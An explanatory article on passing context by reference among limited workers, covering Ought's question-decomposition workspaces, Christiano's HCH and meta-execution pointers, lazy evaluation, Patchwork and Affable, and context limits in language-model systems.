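# Passing Context by Reference: Pointers, Handles and Lazy Expansion When Work Is Split Among Limited Workers

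## Limited-context workers and the ways to hand them data

Passing context by reference is a way to share information among people or programs that each do one piece of a larger task. A worker receives a short name for a long document, such as a number or a file path, and opens the document only if the work calls for it. The alternatives are to copy the whole text into the worker's instructions or to send a summary. Programmers have long faced the same choice when one part of a program hands data to another. Between 2016 and 2019, the AI researcher Paul Christiano and Ought, a non-profit, applied the idea to groups of people who answer questions together, and builders of language-model systems now use it too.

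### Why split the work

The choice of how to hand data to workers matters because workers are limited. A worker here is a person or a running copy of a language model that does one piece of a split task and sees only some of the text. People have limited time, and language models have a limited context window, which *Context windows*, a documentation page from the AI developer Anthropic, defines as all the text a model can refer to while it writes a response, including the response itself. Instructions, earlier messages, tool descriptions and tool results all take up room in it.

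Context windows have become large. Developers measure them in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input. By the rule of thumb in Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*, 200,000 tokens come to about 500 pages, so a million-token window holds about 2,500 pages. That is enough for any ordinary novel, but not for a company's archive or a big software project with its whole history.

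A model's output can also get worse well before its window is full. Hong, Troynikov and Huber named this decline in *Context Rot*, a report from the company Chroma, after finding that models grew less reliable on longer inputs even when the task was simple. Yen, Mani and colleagues (2026) found in *LEAPS* that the strongest newer models have nearly mastered recalling a single fact from a long text, but still get worse with length when they must track a long run of changes or infer a pattern from many examples. The advertised window is therefore a poor guide to how much a model can use, and Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *ATLAS* that the rate of decline differs by model and by task.

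Why this happens is still in dispute. According to Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, part of the cause lies in the architecture: the models relate every token to every other, so a text of *n* tokens contains *n*² pairs, and a text ten times as long contains a hundred times as many. Anthropic speaks of an "attention budget" that each new token draws down. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, puts the blame elsewhere, at least for looking things up. Attention is the operation by which a model weighs the tokens in front of it, and the passage that holds the answer receives the share

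$$\text{share} = \frac{\exp(r)}{\exp(r) + \exp(d_1) + \exp(d_2) + \dots + \exp(d_m)}$$

in which *r* stands for the score of the right passage and *d*₁ to *d*ₘ for the scores of everything else in view. Suppose the right passage scores 5. A thousand unrelated tokens that score −5 each leave it with about 96 per cent of the attention. Two near-copies that also score 5 cut it to a third. On this account a long novel does little harm by being long, and a good deal of harm if three other characters crash cars in it. Liu's evidence comes from small open models and one artificial lookup task, and Liu allows that sheer length may still hurt reasoning.

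Both accounts favour giving a worker a narrow selection of text. In Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems*, for example, a subagent (a language-model worker that another model starts) reads a customer's full order history and returns the 50 to 100 tokens that the main model needs. Anthropic recommends this arrangement when a subtask produces more than about a thousand tokens, most of them irrelevant to the main job, and it is clear what the subagent should extract.

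The other motive for splitting work, oversight, predates large context windows. In a 2018 talk, Ought pointed out that developers mostly train AI systems on their results, so what a system is trying to do goes unobserved. Ought wanted to supervise the reasoning itself by having people break their thinking into small steps, with little information available at each, and recording what each person could see when they acted. A bad outcome would then require a chain of steps that people had endorsed. Ought said this was far from a guarantee of good behaviour, but a better place to start.

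Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* describes one way that splitting work among limited workers can fail. Every worker acts sensibly on what they can see, but the whole still goes wrong because nobody sees all of it. Ought suggested letting workers inspect the record of the entire computation, but doubted that workers who could see only small parts of that record would manage to make sense of it.

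### A tree of questions

Task decomposition means breaking a job into pieces that separate workers can do. In Ought's version, each worker sees a workspace containing a question, some notes, the subquestions asked so far and their answers. The worker can reply, edit the notes or ask a new subquestion. Each subquestion opens a new workspace for another worker, who may ask subquestions in turn, so the workspaces form a tree. Ought proposed a limit of about 15 minutes per workspace, so that no one could build up an understanding that wasn't written down. The only things that pass between workspaces are questions going down the tree and answers coming back up. Each worker divides a budget among their subquestions, which keeps the tree from growing forever.

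Ought's taxonomy uses a multiplication as an example. The top worker sees "What is 351 * 5019?" and asks for 300 × 5019. The answer, 1,505,700, appears in the workspace. The top worker then asks for 50 × 5019, and a worker who isn't told what the product is for replies with 250,950. Finally, the top worker asks for the sum of those two numbers and 5,019, receives 1,761,669, and returns it as the answer.

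With no limit on the number of workers, the tree becomes HCH, an idealisation that Christiano described in 2016. The name stands for "Humans Consulting HCH", and the definition is also circular. A person, Hugh, has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had that same machine. Hugh therefore consults a copy of himself, who consults another copy, without end. Nobody could build this, but Christiano offered it as a precise definition of a person's judgment after as much reflection as they liked, and as a target that real systems of predictors or trained models might approximate. He was unsure whether the approximations would be as capable as the underlying methods or stay faithful to Hugh's judgment.

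However, even an unlimited number of helpers does not let any one of them read more. The multiplication works because its numbers fit inside a question. Ought's counterexample is sorting a list of a million entries, which cannot begin because there is no way to tell the first worker what is on the list. Answers are limited too, so a worker cannot delegate the writing of a long essay if the essay is too large to return as an answer. The 2018 talk gave the example of a question about a novel, "Why did the protagonist crash the car in book X", which nobody can ask in plain text because the book will not fit into the question.

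### Copies and references

Programming has standard terms for two ways of passing data to a function, a named piece of a program that other pieces can call. If a function counts the words in a text, the caller can pass the text by value, which copies every character into memory that belongs to the function. Or the caller can pass it by reference, giving the function only the text's address, which it follows to read the original. A 400-page novel takes up roughly 700,000 bytes, while an address on most current machines takes up eight, regardless of the text's length.

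Copies and addresses differ in more than size. A function that changes its own copy leaves the caller's text alone, whereas one that writes through an address changes the original for everybody who holds that address. A copy also keeps its content when the original disappears. An address is useless to a function that has no access to that part of memory, and misleading if something else has since been stored there.

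The terms mean nearly the same thing for workers as for functions. Passing by value copies the full text into the message, and passing by reference sends a short name that leads to the text. A summary is a new, shorter text that is itself passed by value. A function that follows an address can run through an entire novel in a fraction of a second, but a worker who opens a reference can take in only as much as fits in view. So a reference to something large is useful only if the worker can use it to open one part at a time, such as a page or a chapter.

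### One novel, handed over three ways

Suppose a novel has 400 pages and each worker can read one page, with a little room left for a question and some notes. The one-page limit is exaggerated to make the mechanics easier to see. For a current model, the page stands for the context window and the novel for an archive. On page 41 the heroine, Nora, hides her father's letters under the spare wheel of the car. On page 288 she learns that the police will search the car in the morning. On page 310 she drives it off the harbour wall. The workers are asked why Nora crashed the car.

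**By full copy.** No worker can take the whole book, so a program outside the tree has to cut it up and send one page, with the question, to each of 400 workers. The worker with page 310 sees a crash and no motive. The worker with page 288 sees a police search that might matter and reports it. The worker with page 41 sees a woman packing a car, finds nothing about a crash, and reports nothing. If twenty one-line replies fit on a page, twenty more workers condense the 400 replies to twenty, and one last worker reads those and answers that Nora was running from the police. The answer is wrong even though every word of the novel reached some worker intact. To do better, the last worker would need to suspect the luggage and have all 400 pages sent out again with a new question.

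**By summary.** Workers condense the book in advance, page by page and then line by line, until the plot fits on one page. A single worker sees that page and the question. This takes little work, and the same page can be reused for the next question. But the workers who condensed page 41 did not know that anyone would ask about the crash, so they kept only "Nora packs the car and leaves home". At a later stage, another worker changed the drive off the wall to "loses control of the car". The worker who gets the question therefore reasonably answers that the crash was an accident.

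A chain of workers is a variant of this. Each worker knows the question, reads one page along with the previous worker's notes, updates the notes and passes them on. This works better than a summary written without knowing the question, but the worker at page 41 still has to decide whether to use a line of the very limited space on some old letters, 269 pages before they turn out to matter.

**By reference.** The first worker sees only the line "Why did Nora crash the car in #1?", where #1 stands for the novel. (Ought used numbers like this in its question-answering schemes.) The worker asks a subquestion, "Where in #1 does Nora crash the car?", passing the book on without reading it. Other workers search the book and return #2, which stands for page 310. The first worker opens #2, reads that Nora glanced at the boot before she turned the wheel, and asks "What is in the boot of the car in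 #1?" The reply mentions the letters and adds #3, which stands for page 41. Another subquestion, about who else was after the letters, returns the police search and #4. The worker can now answer correctly after reading one page and a few short replies, and anyone who doubts the answer can open #3 and #4 to check.

Some worker had to look through the pages for each search, so three subquestions may mean three passes over the book. In exchange, the first worker could go back to the original wording once it was clear what to look for.

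### Three ways to lose information

The wrong answers about Nora came about in different ways, and real systems lose information in the same ways.

Text that exceeds a limit may be rejected or cut. Anthropic's API rejects an over-long prompt with an error, which is better than cutting it silently. Chat applications may instead drop the oldest messages to make room for new ones, and the test harness that Huang and colleagues used removes the middle of any text too long for the model under test. Unless something marks the gap, the worker receiving the text cannot know that any is missing.

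Summarizing can also lose information. When a conversation nears the end of the context window, many systems replace it with a summary and continue from there. This is called compaction. Anthropic warns that overly aggressive compaction discards details whose importance only becomes clear later. Subagents carry the same risk, since one may read tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of one or two thousand.

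A worker may never receive a fact it needs, because the sender chooses what to include and may not know what the worker will need. This is a constant risk in a tree of isolated workspaces, where a worker whose subquestion leaves out a relevant fact has no hint that the fact exists.

A reference can in principle prevent the first two, but not the third. The name is too short to need cutting, and the text behind it stays whole and word for word, so a later worker can recover what a summary left out. However, a sender who saw no point in the letters will not send a reference to page 41 either. The sender can easily send a reference to the entire novel instead, but this helps only if the recipient thinks to search it. Much therefore depends on how well the name indicates what the text contains. Anthropic's advice on context engineering gives the example of a file called test_utils.py, which means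 one thing in a folder of tests and another among a program's core files. Folder names, sizes and dates all help a worker guess what is worth opening. The bare label #1 offers no such help, so the worker has to rely on the wording of the question around it.

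## Pointers inside messages: passing text on without reading it

A label like #1 is useful only if workers can put it in a question, open it and pass it on to someone else. Paul Christiano worked out rules for this in a scheme he called meta-execution, and Ought restated the core rules in its taxonomy, using notation that is easier to follow.

### Messages and four operations

In meta-execution, workers exchange only messages, which are pieces of text that can contain pointers in place of words. A pointer refers either to another message, which may contain its own pointers, or to an agent, which is a worker together with everything that worker has seen so far. A tree of short messages can therefore hold a text of any length.

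A worker begins with one message in view and has four possible moves. The worker can view a pointer, which shows the message behind it with that message's own pointers still closed. The worker can also start a new agent and get a pointer to it, ask an agent something by sending it a message and getting a reply, or reply, which ends the job and sends a message to whoever asked. Every view and every question uses part of a budget. Nobody can change a message once it exists, so a worker who wants to correct a list makes a new one that reuses parts of the old.

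Christiano's *alba*, a small Python program in which a person at a keyboard can play the worker, turns these moves into typed commands. "view #3" opens a message. "ask", followed by a question, starts a new agent and puts the question to it, while "ask@1" sends a question to an existing agent. "reflect" gives workers a pointer to themselves, which they can put in a reply. To hide part of a question, the worker types that part in brackets. Whoever receives "What is the capital of (the country France)?" sees "What is the capital of #1?" The numbers are local to each workspace, so one worker's #5 may be #1 on the next worker's screen, and two workers cannot tell by comparing numbers whether they hold the same thing.

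Meta-execution adds a layer of indirection. The tree starts from a question about the task, "What should an agent in state #1 do after receiving input #2?", rather than from the task itself, such as a question about a novel. The workers decide piece by piece what the agent should do, and a program then does it. In *What does meta execution without indirection look like*, Donovan wondered what this extra layer was for and guessed that the pointers mainly make the tree more capable, while the indirection mainly makes it more secure. That fits Ought's remark that a text that would make one reader malfunction may be safe to examine in small pieces.

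The tree's final reply may be a message full of pointers, too long for anyone to read. Christiano's program gets ordinary text out of it by asking further questions. It asks for the first character, then for what remains when that character is removed. It gets each character as a number, which it works out by asking whether the number is zero and, if not, whether it is even or odd. In principle, yes-or-no answers are enough to produce the whole output.

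### A multiplication, worker by worker

In the plain-text version of 351 × 5019, the worker who got the subquestion 300 × 5019 saw both numbers immediately. Suppose the first worker, Ada, uses Ought's square brackets and types "What is [300] * [5019]?" The next worker, Ben, sees "What is #1 * #2?" He can tell that he is being asked for a product, but he can't see which numbers to multiply.

Ben asks "Is #1 equal to 1?" This is a good first question because, if the answer is yes, he can reply "#2" and finish without reading either number. Carla views the pointer, sees 300 and replies "No", without knowing that a multiplication is under way. Ben then views #2 and reads 5019.

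Ought's example stops there, but it could continue as follows. Ben splits the number he has read and asks "What is #1 * [5000]?" and "What is #1 * [19]?" Dev and Emma open their factors and put their results in brackets, so Ben sees only #3 and #4. He asks "What is #3 + #4?", Farid opens both and adds them, and Ben gets back #5. He replies "#5" to Ada, who opens it and reads 1,505,700.

| Worker | Question on screen | Numbers the worker read | Numbers the worker passed on unread |
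|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | What is 351 * 5019? | 351; 5019; 1,505,700 | none |
| Ben | What is #1 * #2? | 5019 | 300; 1,500,000; 5700; 1,505,700 |
| Carla | Is #1 equal to 1? | 300 | none |
| Dev | What is #1 * #2? | 300; 5000 | none |
| Emma | What is #1 * #2? | 300; 19 | none |
| Farid | What is #1 + #2? | 1,500,000; 5700 | none |

Ben delivered the right product without learning one of its factors or the result. He also could not have noticed if Dev had been off by a zero. The arrangement takes six people to do the work of two, which makes no sense for numbers this short. It starts to make sense when the numbers have a million digits and no worker could read a whole one. According to Ought's 2018 talk, numbers of that size would themselves have to be nested pointer structures.

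### A book stored as a linked list

A linked list is a chain in which each link holds a piece of content and a pointer to the next link. Ought stores a book this way, using the opening of Ayn Rand's *Atlas Shrugged*. The worker's screen shows "Summarize the book #1." Viewing #1 shows the first sentence, "Who is John Galt?", followed by #2. Viewing #2 shows the second sentence and #3, and viewing #3 shows the third sentence and #4. The worker has now read three sentences and has a pointer, #4, to the rest of the novel.

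Ought doesn't write the summary. The obvious way to get one is for the worker to ask "Summarize the book #4", wait, and merge the reply with the three sentences on its screen. The next worker does the same. A book of 9,000 sentences would need 3,000 workers, each waiting for the next. Each worker sees three of the original sentences and a summary of everything after them. The ending reaches the first worker after being condensed 2,999 times, and no worker has read both the first and last pages in the author's words.

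Much of the trouble comes from the shape of the list. Suppose a program stores the same book as a tree. The top message holds 25 pointers to other messages, each of those holds 25 pointers to further messages, and each of those holds 25 pointers to single sentences. The tree has room for 15,625 sentences, and a reader starting at the top can reach any of them in four views. In the list, reaching the last sentence takes 9,000 views. Readers use structures like these without thinking of them as pointers, as in Ought's example of a page on a screen with arrows for the next and previous page.

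A worker can sometimes process a list without reading the instruction or the items. Given "Apply #1 to every item in #2," the worker asks whether #2 is empty and learns that it isn't, then asks for its first item and the remainder, and gets #3 and #4. The worker then asks "What is the result of applying #1 to #3?" and "Apply #1 to every item in #4." The replies are #5 and #6, and the worker answers with "the list that starts with #5 and continues with #6". The worker never learns whether #1 was an instruction to translate into French or to count commas. Ought expected many workspaces to do nothing more than this. The same steps work for every instruction and every list, so they are easy to record and replay.

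### Running any program, and finding the right one

Subquestions and pointers together are computationally universal, meaning that with enough workers and time they can carry out any procedure a computer can. Ought gives two arguments for this. One is that a tree of workers could act as an interpreter for Scheme, a simple programming language, by following a well-known textbook recipe. The other uses a Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer. It has a tape of squares with a symbol on each, a current position on the tape, a current state from a short list, and a fixed table of rules. For each pair of state and symbol, a rule gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state.

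One worker can perform one step. Its question might be: "The state is S, the current square shows 1, the squares to the left are #1 and those to the right are #2. What is the final result?" The worker finds the rule for S and 1, which is to write a 0, move right and enter state T. It then views #2, which contains "1, then #3". Its new question gives the state as T, the current square as 1, the squares to the left as "[0, then #1]" and those to the right as #3. The worker reads one state, one rule and two symbols, however long the tape is.

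Hubinger (2020), in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, used the same construction to ask how hard a problem such a tree could solve in theory. He treated the person as an algorithm whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, and assumed that every helper answers perfectly. With pointers, the tree can solve every yes-or-no problem that some program can always solve in finite time. Without pointers, his first construction had to write the whole tape into each question, which limited it to problems that need only moderate memory.

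He soon found a way round that in *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, where workers recompute the tape instead of passing it along. A worker asks what is on square *j* after step *i*, and helpers work that out by asking about step *i* − 1, and so on back to the start. This works as long as *i* and *j* are short enough to write down, so in theory even plain-text questions are enough for computations whose number of steps is exponential in the length of the question. They may be enough for more, since Hubinger proved only lower bounds.

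However, both proofs assume that a person can read a problem of any length and copy it into a subquestion, given time in proportion to its length. Ought's worker has fifteen minutes. A commenter on Hubinger's post pointed out that complexity theory counts multiplying a trillion numbers as an easy problem, though no human can do it. For people and models with a fixed reading limit, the practical benefit of pointers is that large inputs can enter the tree and large outputs can leave it, whereas recomputing cannot fit a million-entry list into the first question.

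Universality also covers only running a program that somebody already has, and nobody has a table of rules for explaining why Nora crashed the car. Ought concluded in its 2018 talk that if the tree fails at a problem, it will be because short tasks could not be combined to find the right program, since running the program is always possible. The talk's hard example is an exercise from the middle of a mathematics textbook. A student who gets that far has solved dozens of easier problems and picked up habits of thought. A succession of strangers with fifteen minutes each has to write all of that down in some form, and Ought wasn't sure how they could do it.

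Its partial answer was to use the tree to look for the method too. A worker asks "What approach should we take to problem #1?", receives #2, and asks for the result of carrying out approach #2 on problem #1. In the taxonomy's example, the question is how many US dimes would fill a bathtub. One reply is "#2 is a list of 5 approaches", and the worker, without reading any of them, has other people apply each one. More work on the search can lead to a completely different method. But the people searching also have small workspaces and short shifts, and only experiments can show whether they will find a good decomposition.

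### Summaries, searches, citations and agents

A summary such as "Nora loses control of the car" gives the reader content that somebody else selected. The worker who holds #1 knows nothing about the novel yet but can still get to page 41.

A search query describes what the searcher wants and leaves others to find it. It may return nothing, the wrong page, or a different page next week. "Where in #1 does Nora crash the car?" is a query that contains a pointer, #1, and a good reply contains another pointer, to page 310. Opening that pointer always brings up the same text, but whether it is the right text depends on the worker who searched.

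Citations are more like pointers. "Page 41 of the novel" is short and leads to the full wording. Unlike #3, it means the same thing to everyone, but it works only for a reader who can get the book. Anybody can also cite a page that doesn't exist. In Christiano's scheme, workers get pointers to messages from the messages they receive or by bracketing their own text, and a made-up number refers to nothing.

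A pointer to an agent lets a worker ask that agent questions. Ought writes these pointers with an @ sign. In its example, a worker asks @1 about the size of a football field, and the answer arrives with a new pointer, @2, which stands for the same agent after the exchange. The follow-up "What about a soccer field?" should go to @2, because @1 still refers to the agent before it was asked about the football field. Older versions remain available, so a worker can ask @2 five different follow-ups and get five independent answers. Messages can also contain these pointers, so a worker can tell one agent to have @2 and @3 debate question #1.

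The version of HCH that allows this is called strong HCH. In weak HCH, a helper answers once and can't take follow-ups. (People use these terms loosely. For example, Hubinger's proof for strong HCH relies only on pointers to text.) People cannot be saved and reloaded, so Ought proposed that a different person take over the workspace for each follow-up and work from its written record. Anything the previous person thought but didn't write down is lost. This is less of a problem for language models, because the text of an exchange is normally all that passes from one turn to the next.

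Agent pointers can also defeat the purpose of splitting the work. A worker who sends every question to the latest version of one helper is relying on one long train of thought, and the record of it will eventually exceed what the helper can read. People outside the tree, such as a customer in a live conversation, can't be returned to an earlier version. Ought suggested a separate kind of pointer for them, written &1, which nobody can copy. A worker who passes &1 to a helper no longer has it, and sending one message through it uses it up and returns &2.

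### Borderline cases

A pointer stands for text that the message does not show, but the words around it can reveal some of what that text says. Someone who reads "the novel in which Nora drives off the harbour wall (#1)" learns how the story ends without opening anything. It is best to treat the phrase as two parts. The words are text passed by value, in effect a very short summary, and only #1 is a pointer. The summary may not match the text behind the pointer. A worker who forwards "a list of 5 approaches (#2)" without opening it is trusting whoever wrote the description that #2 contains five items and that they are approaches.

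The opposite case is a pointer whose content is almost entirely more pointers. In Ought's illustration of meta-execution, #1 opens to "The question that starts with word #2 and continues with words #3". Opening #2 gives a word that starts with letter #4 and continues with letters #5, and #4 turns out to be "R". If the word is "Read", a worker needs nine views to reach the last letter and a tenth to learn that there are no more. Because each view expands only one layer, listing the messages a worker has opened is more accurate than calling the whole text read or unread.

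Pointers don't always save space, either. In the multiplication, #1 stood for 300, which is barely longer. The pointer hid the number from Ben but not from Ada, who had typed it.

### What happens to the limit on questions and answers

Ought's case for pointers in the 2018 talk was that plain-text questions and answers severely limit the "bandwidth" of the system, meaning how much can pass between one workspace and another. Written out step by step, the argument goes like this:

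1. A worker can read and write only a small amount of text.
2. With plain text, the sender of a question or answer writes all of it and the recipient sees all of it.
3. So nothing larger than a worker's limit, such as a novel or a long essay, can pass between two workspaces.
4. A pointer takes up the same small space whatever is behind it.
5. Workers can put pointers into questions and answers without opening them, and can build new messages out of old pointers.
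6. So a question or an answer can carry something of any size.

This holds if somebody has already cut the large thing into pieces small enough to view. A program can cut a novel at the page breaks. A contract is harder to cut, because a definition on page 3 may govern a clause on page 90, and a worker who opens only page 90 will misread the clause.

Pointers let a worker pass text of any length up the tree, but they don't increase how much it can read. Suppose a worker drafts an outline for an essay, asks five others for a section each, gets back #1 to #5, and replies with "the essay made up of #1, #2, #3, #4 and #5". The author of the fourth section has not read the second, and the worker who assembled the essay has read neither. The sections may repeat or contradict each other unless the worker has them compared, which takes more work.

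### Somebody must still read the data

Pointers do not reduce the reading needed to answer a question that depends on all of the data. To establish that no dog appears in a 400-page novel, workers with one-page limits still have to open 400 pages between them. Pointers do save the people in between from reading what they only pass on. When Ada's question passes through Ben, Ben does not have to read the number that Dev will need.

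To sort Ought's list of a million entries with pointers, workers split the list in half repeatedly, then merge the halves back together by comparing two entries at a time. A standard method of this kind takes up to about 19 million comparisons. If each takes a worker one minute, the sort takes 36 years of labour around the clock, and no single person reads the whole list. If the workers store the sorted list as a binary tree, they can then find an entry with about twenty comparisons, without opening the rest.

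Worse, nobody may read the data at all. A worker who receives "Summarize the book #1" can ask a helper to "Summarize the book #1", and the helper can do the same. Every message is well formed, so only the shrinking budget stops the chain, and the reply is then an apology or a guess.

Ought accepted in principle that large trees could take a very large amount of work, because it did not plan to run them. It planned to train a fast model to imitate the output of a small tree of workers, use copies of that model as the workers in another small tree, and repeat. Ought said in May 2018 that doing this in rich domains would require substantially better machine learning than existed then.

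## Lazy expansion: opening a pointer only when its content is needed

In the multiplication, Ben passed on two kinds of number without reading them. The 300 behind #1 existed before he started, and he didn't open the pointer. The product behind #3 didn't exist until Dev worked it out. But Ben's next question, "What is #3 + #4?", is the same whatever the two products are, so he could have asked it while Dev was still multiplying.

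A worker can therefore delay reading content or delay computing it. Reading late saves room in the worker's view, and computing late saves work, because Dev can skip the multiplication if nobody ever needs #3. A worker can only delay reading a novel, since its text already exists, but can delay both computing and reading the answer to a subquestion.

### Call by value, call by name and call by need

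The same choice arises in programming languages when a function is given an expression such as 1 + 2. Under call by value, the computer works out the sum before the function starts. (The "value" here contrasts with an unfinished sum, not with an address.) Under call by name, it passes the unfinished sum and works it out at each use. Under call by need, it works out the sum at the first use and keeps the result for later ones. *The call-by-need lambda calculus* (Ariola and Felleisen, 1997) gives the example of a function that computes *x* + *x* + *x*. If *x* is 1 + 2, call by name works out 1 + 2 three times and call by need does so once.

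*A Lazy Evaluator* (Henderson and Morris, 1976) describes a way of running Lisp programs that takes a step only when something needs its result and never takes the same step twice. Its example is a function *g*(*x*, *y*) that returns 1 if *x* is 0 and *y* × *y* otherwise. Neither call by value nor call by name is best for *y* in every case, because the function uses *y* either twice or not at all. The table shows how often the computer works out *y*.

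| Rule for *y* | If *x* is 0 | If *x* is not 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Call by value | once | once |
| Call by name | never | twice |
| Call by need | never | once |

The lazy evaluator gets the last row by using pointers. It replaces *x* and *y* with pointers to the two unevaluated expressions, then evaluates the first. If the result is 0, it returns 1 without evaluating the second. Otherwise it evaluates the second expression and overwrites it with the resulting number, so later uses of *y* don't repeat the work. Overwriting is safe because Henderson and Morris used a form of Lisp without assignment, in which no program can change a value later. Immutable messages protect a tree of workers in the same way.

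Henderson and Morris applied the rule to lists as well, so that the computer works out an item only when a later step selects it. The first item of a pair is available even if computing the other would take forever. A program can also compare two enormous nested lists, one beginning with A and the other with B, and return "false" without computing the rest. Likewise, a worker who has to decide whether #1 and #2 are the same book can open just the first sentence of each. Ought suggested in its taxonomy that delaying subtasks this way, and doing them only in as much detail as the recipient requires, might reduce the human work in a tree.

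### Patchwork: what a person sees and when they wait

Ought's *Patchwork*, a command-line program from 2018, lets people try lazy expansion. The user sees a context, a fixed snapshot of a workspace. It shows the question, a scratchpad for notes and the wording of any subquestions. Everything else is hidden behind locked pointers such as $12. The pointer $a1 is the answer to the first subquestion, and $w1 is the workspace that produced that answer. When the user opens a pointer, its name and text appear together in square brackets, as in "[$1: Hello, world]".

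The person can ask, reply and edit the notes as in any of Ought's workspaces, and can open a pointer with the command "unlock". Unlocking leaves the current context unchanged and creates a successor, a new snapshot in which the pointer's content is visible. If that content is an unfinished answer, Patchwork delays the successor until the answer is ready. The person can still put the locked pointer into other questions before then, since only unlocking causes a wait.

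Suppose the question is "Why did Nora crash the car in $12?", where $12 is the novel. Without waiting for answers, the worker asks "What was in the boot when Nora crashed the car in $12?", "Who else in $12 was looking for $a1?" and "How did Nora find out about $a2 in $12?" The worker then types "unlock $a3", and the successor context appears when the third answer is ready. The worker who gets the second question can hardly search the novel for people who want an unknown object, so that worker has to unlock $a1, the first answer, and wait for it. This moves the wait for the first answer from the worker who asked for it to the worker who needs its content.

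Patchwork keeps all text in a store that holds only one copy of identical data. If two people write the same text, the second gets the address of the first copy. An unfinished answer also has an address, called a promise, and the store keeps a list of who is waiting for it. When the answer arrives and matches a text already in the store, Patchwork redirects the promise to the existing copy. This lets the program recognise identical contexts even when different people produced them.

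Ought calls the system lazy, and its README defines this to mean that only the successor of an unlock waits for the unlocked result. This ensures that a result is read only when needed. Whether it is also computed only when needed depends on the scheduler, the part of the program that carries out people's commands in turn and chooses which context to show to whom. The waiting rule would not stop the scheduler from assigning someone to work on $a2 before anyone wants its content.

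Many systems for language models compute early on purpose, because waiting is their main problem. *Opportunistically Parallel Lambda Calculus* (2024) presents Opal, a scripting language that sends out independent calls to models and other services in parallel. The paper includes a proof that every such call eventually runs. Opal scripts ran up to 6.2 times as fast as ordinary Python that makes one call after another.

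Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Concurrency without Model Changes*, built AsyncFC, which comes closer to Patchwork. When a model calls a tool, such as a test run or a web search, AsyncFC starts the tool and immediately gives the model a placeholder, known as a future. The model can pass the future to its next tool call without knowing what it stands for. If the model can't go on without the content, it calls a function named await_future. Feng and colleagues give the greatest possible speed-up as

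$$R = \frac{T_{\text{model}} + T_{\text{tools}}}{\max(T_{\text{model}},\ T_{\text{chain}})}$$

where *T* stands for time: the time the model spends writing, the total running time of the tools, and the time taken by the longest chain of tool calls that have to wait for one another. If the model writes for 60 seconds and the tools run for 120, of which the longest chain takes 60, the job could run three times as fast. If every call depends on the one before, the chain takes the full 120 seconds and the limit drops to 1.5.

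On 300 software repair tasks from SWE-bench Lite, GPT-5.6 Sol finished 1.40 times as fast with AsyncFC and solved 79.3 per cent of them, against 79.0 per cent without it. The model evidently coped with values it couldn't see. But AsyncFC inserts finished results into the conversation between the model's turns, whether or not the model has asked for them, so it saves time but no space in the context. In Patchwork, by contrast, an answer stays locked until somebody opens it.

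### Reusing a decision for content nobody looked at

Opening pointers late also lets a program reuse decisions, which Ought calls caching. Patchwork treats the person at the keyboard as a pure function, meaning that the same context always leads to the same action. The program can therefore record the action taken in each context and repeat it when that context recurs. If the context contains a locked pointer, the person chose the action without seeing the pointer's content, so the recorded action applies whatever that content is.

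The taxonomy's example is the question "What is the length of list #1?" A worker can answer it with six decisions.

| What the worker knows so far | What the worker does |
|---|---|
| Only the question | Asks "Is #1 empty?" |
| #1 is empty | Replies "0" |
| #1 is not empty | Asks "What is the remainder of list #1?" |
| The remainder is #2 | Asks "What is the length of list #2?" |
| The length of #2 is #3 | Asks "What is 1 + #3?" |
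| The sum is #4 | Replies "#4" |

The question about #2 opens a new workspace that looks exactly like the original one, so the same decisions apply there. A list of *n* items takes 5*n* + 2 decisions, or 5,002 for a thousand items, and people have to make only six of them. A list with a single item is enough to teach all six, because its remainder is the empty list. (In Patchwork, unlocking the "yes" or "no" would be one more decision.)

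Some helpers benefit more than others. A helper asked "What is the remainder of list #1?" opens the list once and replies with the pointer to the rest, which is the same action every time. But a helper asked "What is 1 + #3?" has to look at the number, and a thousand-item list produces a thousand different sums, from 1 + 0 to 1 + 999. Those sums need a thousand human answers, unless the workers also keep digits behind pointers and handle numbers one digit at a time, so that a few rules about nines and carrying cover them all.

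Ought tested how far decision reuse can go with Affable, the successor to Patchwork, which Derek Elkins wrote in the programming language Haskell. The test used the lambda calculus, a tiny language in which everything is a function. In its notation, λx.x is the function that returns whatever it receives. Ought's *Foundations*, a progress report, describes how Elkins worked through the question "What does [expression] evaluate to?" for two expressions:

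- (λx.x)(λy.y), which hands one function to another that returns it unchanged
- (λx.λy.x)(λw.w)(λz.z), which hands over two functions and returns the first

After that, Affable evaluated every later expression without asking a person anything. These included exponentiation, with numbers encoded as functions, and loops that never end. Elkins checked what the program had learned by printing the recorded decisions as code and reading them.

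Two examples were enough because Elkins used a known method, the CEK machine, which tracks the current expression, the variables' values so far and the work still to do. It has only a few rules, such as "to apply a function to an argument, set the argument aside and evaluate the function first". None of them depends on what the argument contains, so the argument can stay behind a pointer. The second expression probably covered cases that the first had not. To evaluate it, for instance, the machine has to look past the value of y to find the value of x.

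The result shows that a finite number of human decisions is enough to automate running any program, though workers still have to find the right program first. Automatic replay can also get stuck in a loop with nobody watching. Patchwork explicitly checks for this. Ought expected shrinking budgets to make the check unnecessary, but showing a budget on the screen also makes otherwise identical contexts differ.

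### Opening a pointer too early

Opening a pointer too early can prevent the program from reusing a worker's decisions. Suppose a worker who has to count the items in #1 first opens it to check that it is a list, and sees "banana, then #2". Every later decision in that workspace is made with "banana" visible, so the program can reuse it only for lists that begin with "banana". If the list holds a thousand different items and every worker does the same, people have to make the same decisions a thousand times.

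Storing the list as nested pointers can prevent this. If #1 opens to "item #2, then #3", opening it does little harm, because every non-empty list opens to the same words. Ought's sample question for Patchwork is "is the list [[a] [[b] [[c] [[d] []]]]] sorted?", where the brackets put each item and each remainder behind its own pointer. The way a question is typed matters too. Typing "What is 300 * 5019?" without brackets ties the next worker's decisions to those two numbers before that worker has done anything.

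But a worker who opens nothing will miss things, because a decision based only on the visible text is the same whatever #1 contains, and it may be wrong for some contents. If #1 contains an apology instead of a list, "Is #1 empty?" gets a truthful "No", and the recorded decisions lead to a request for the rest of the apology. The first worker's precaution would have caught that.

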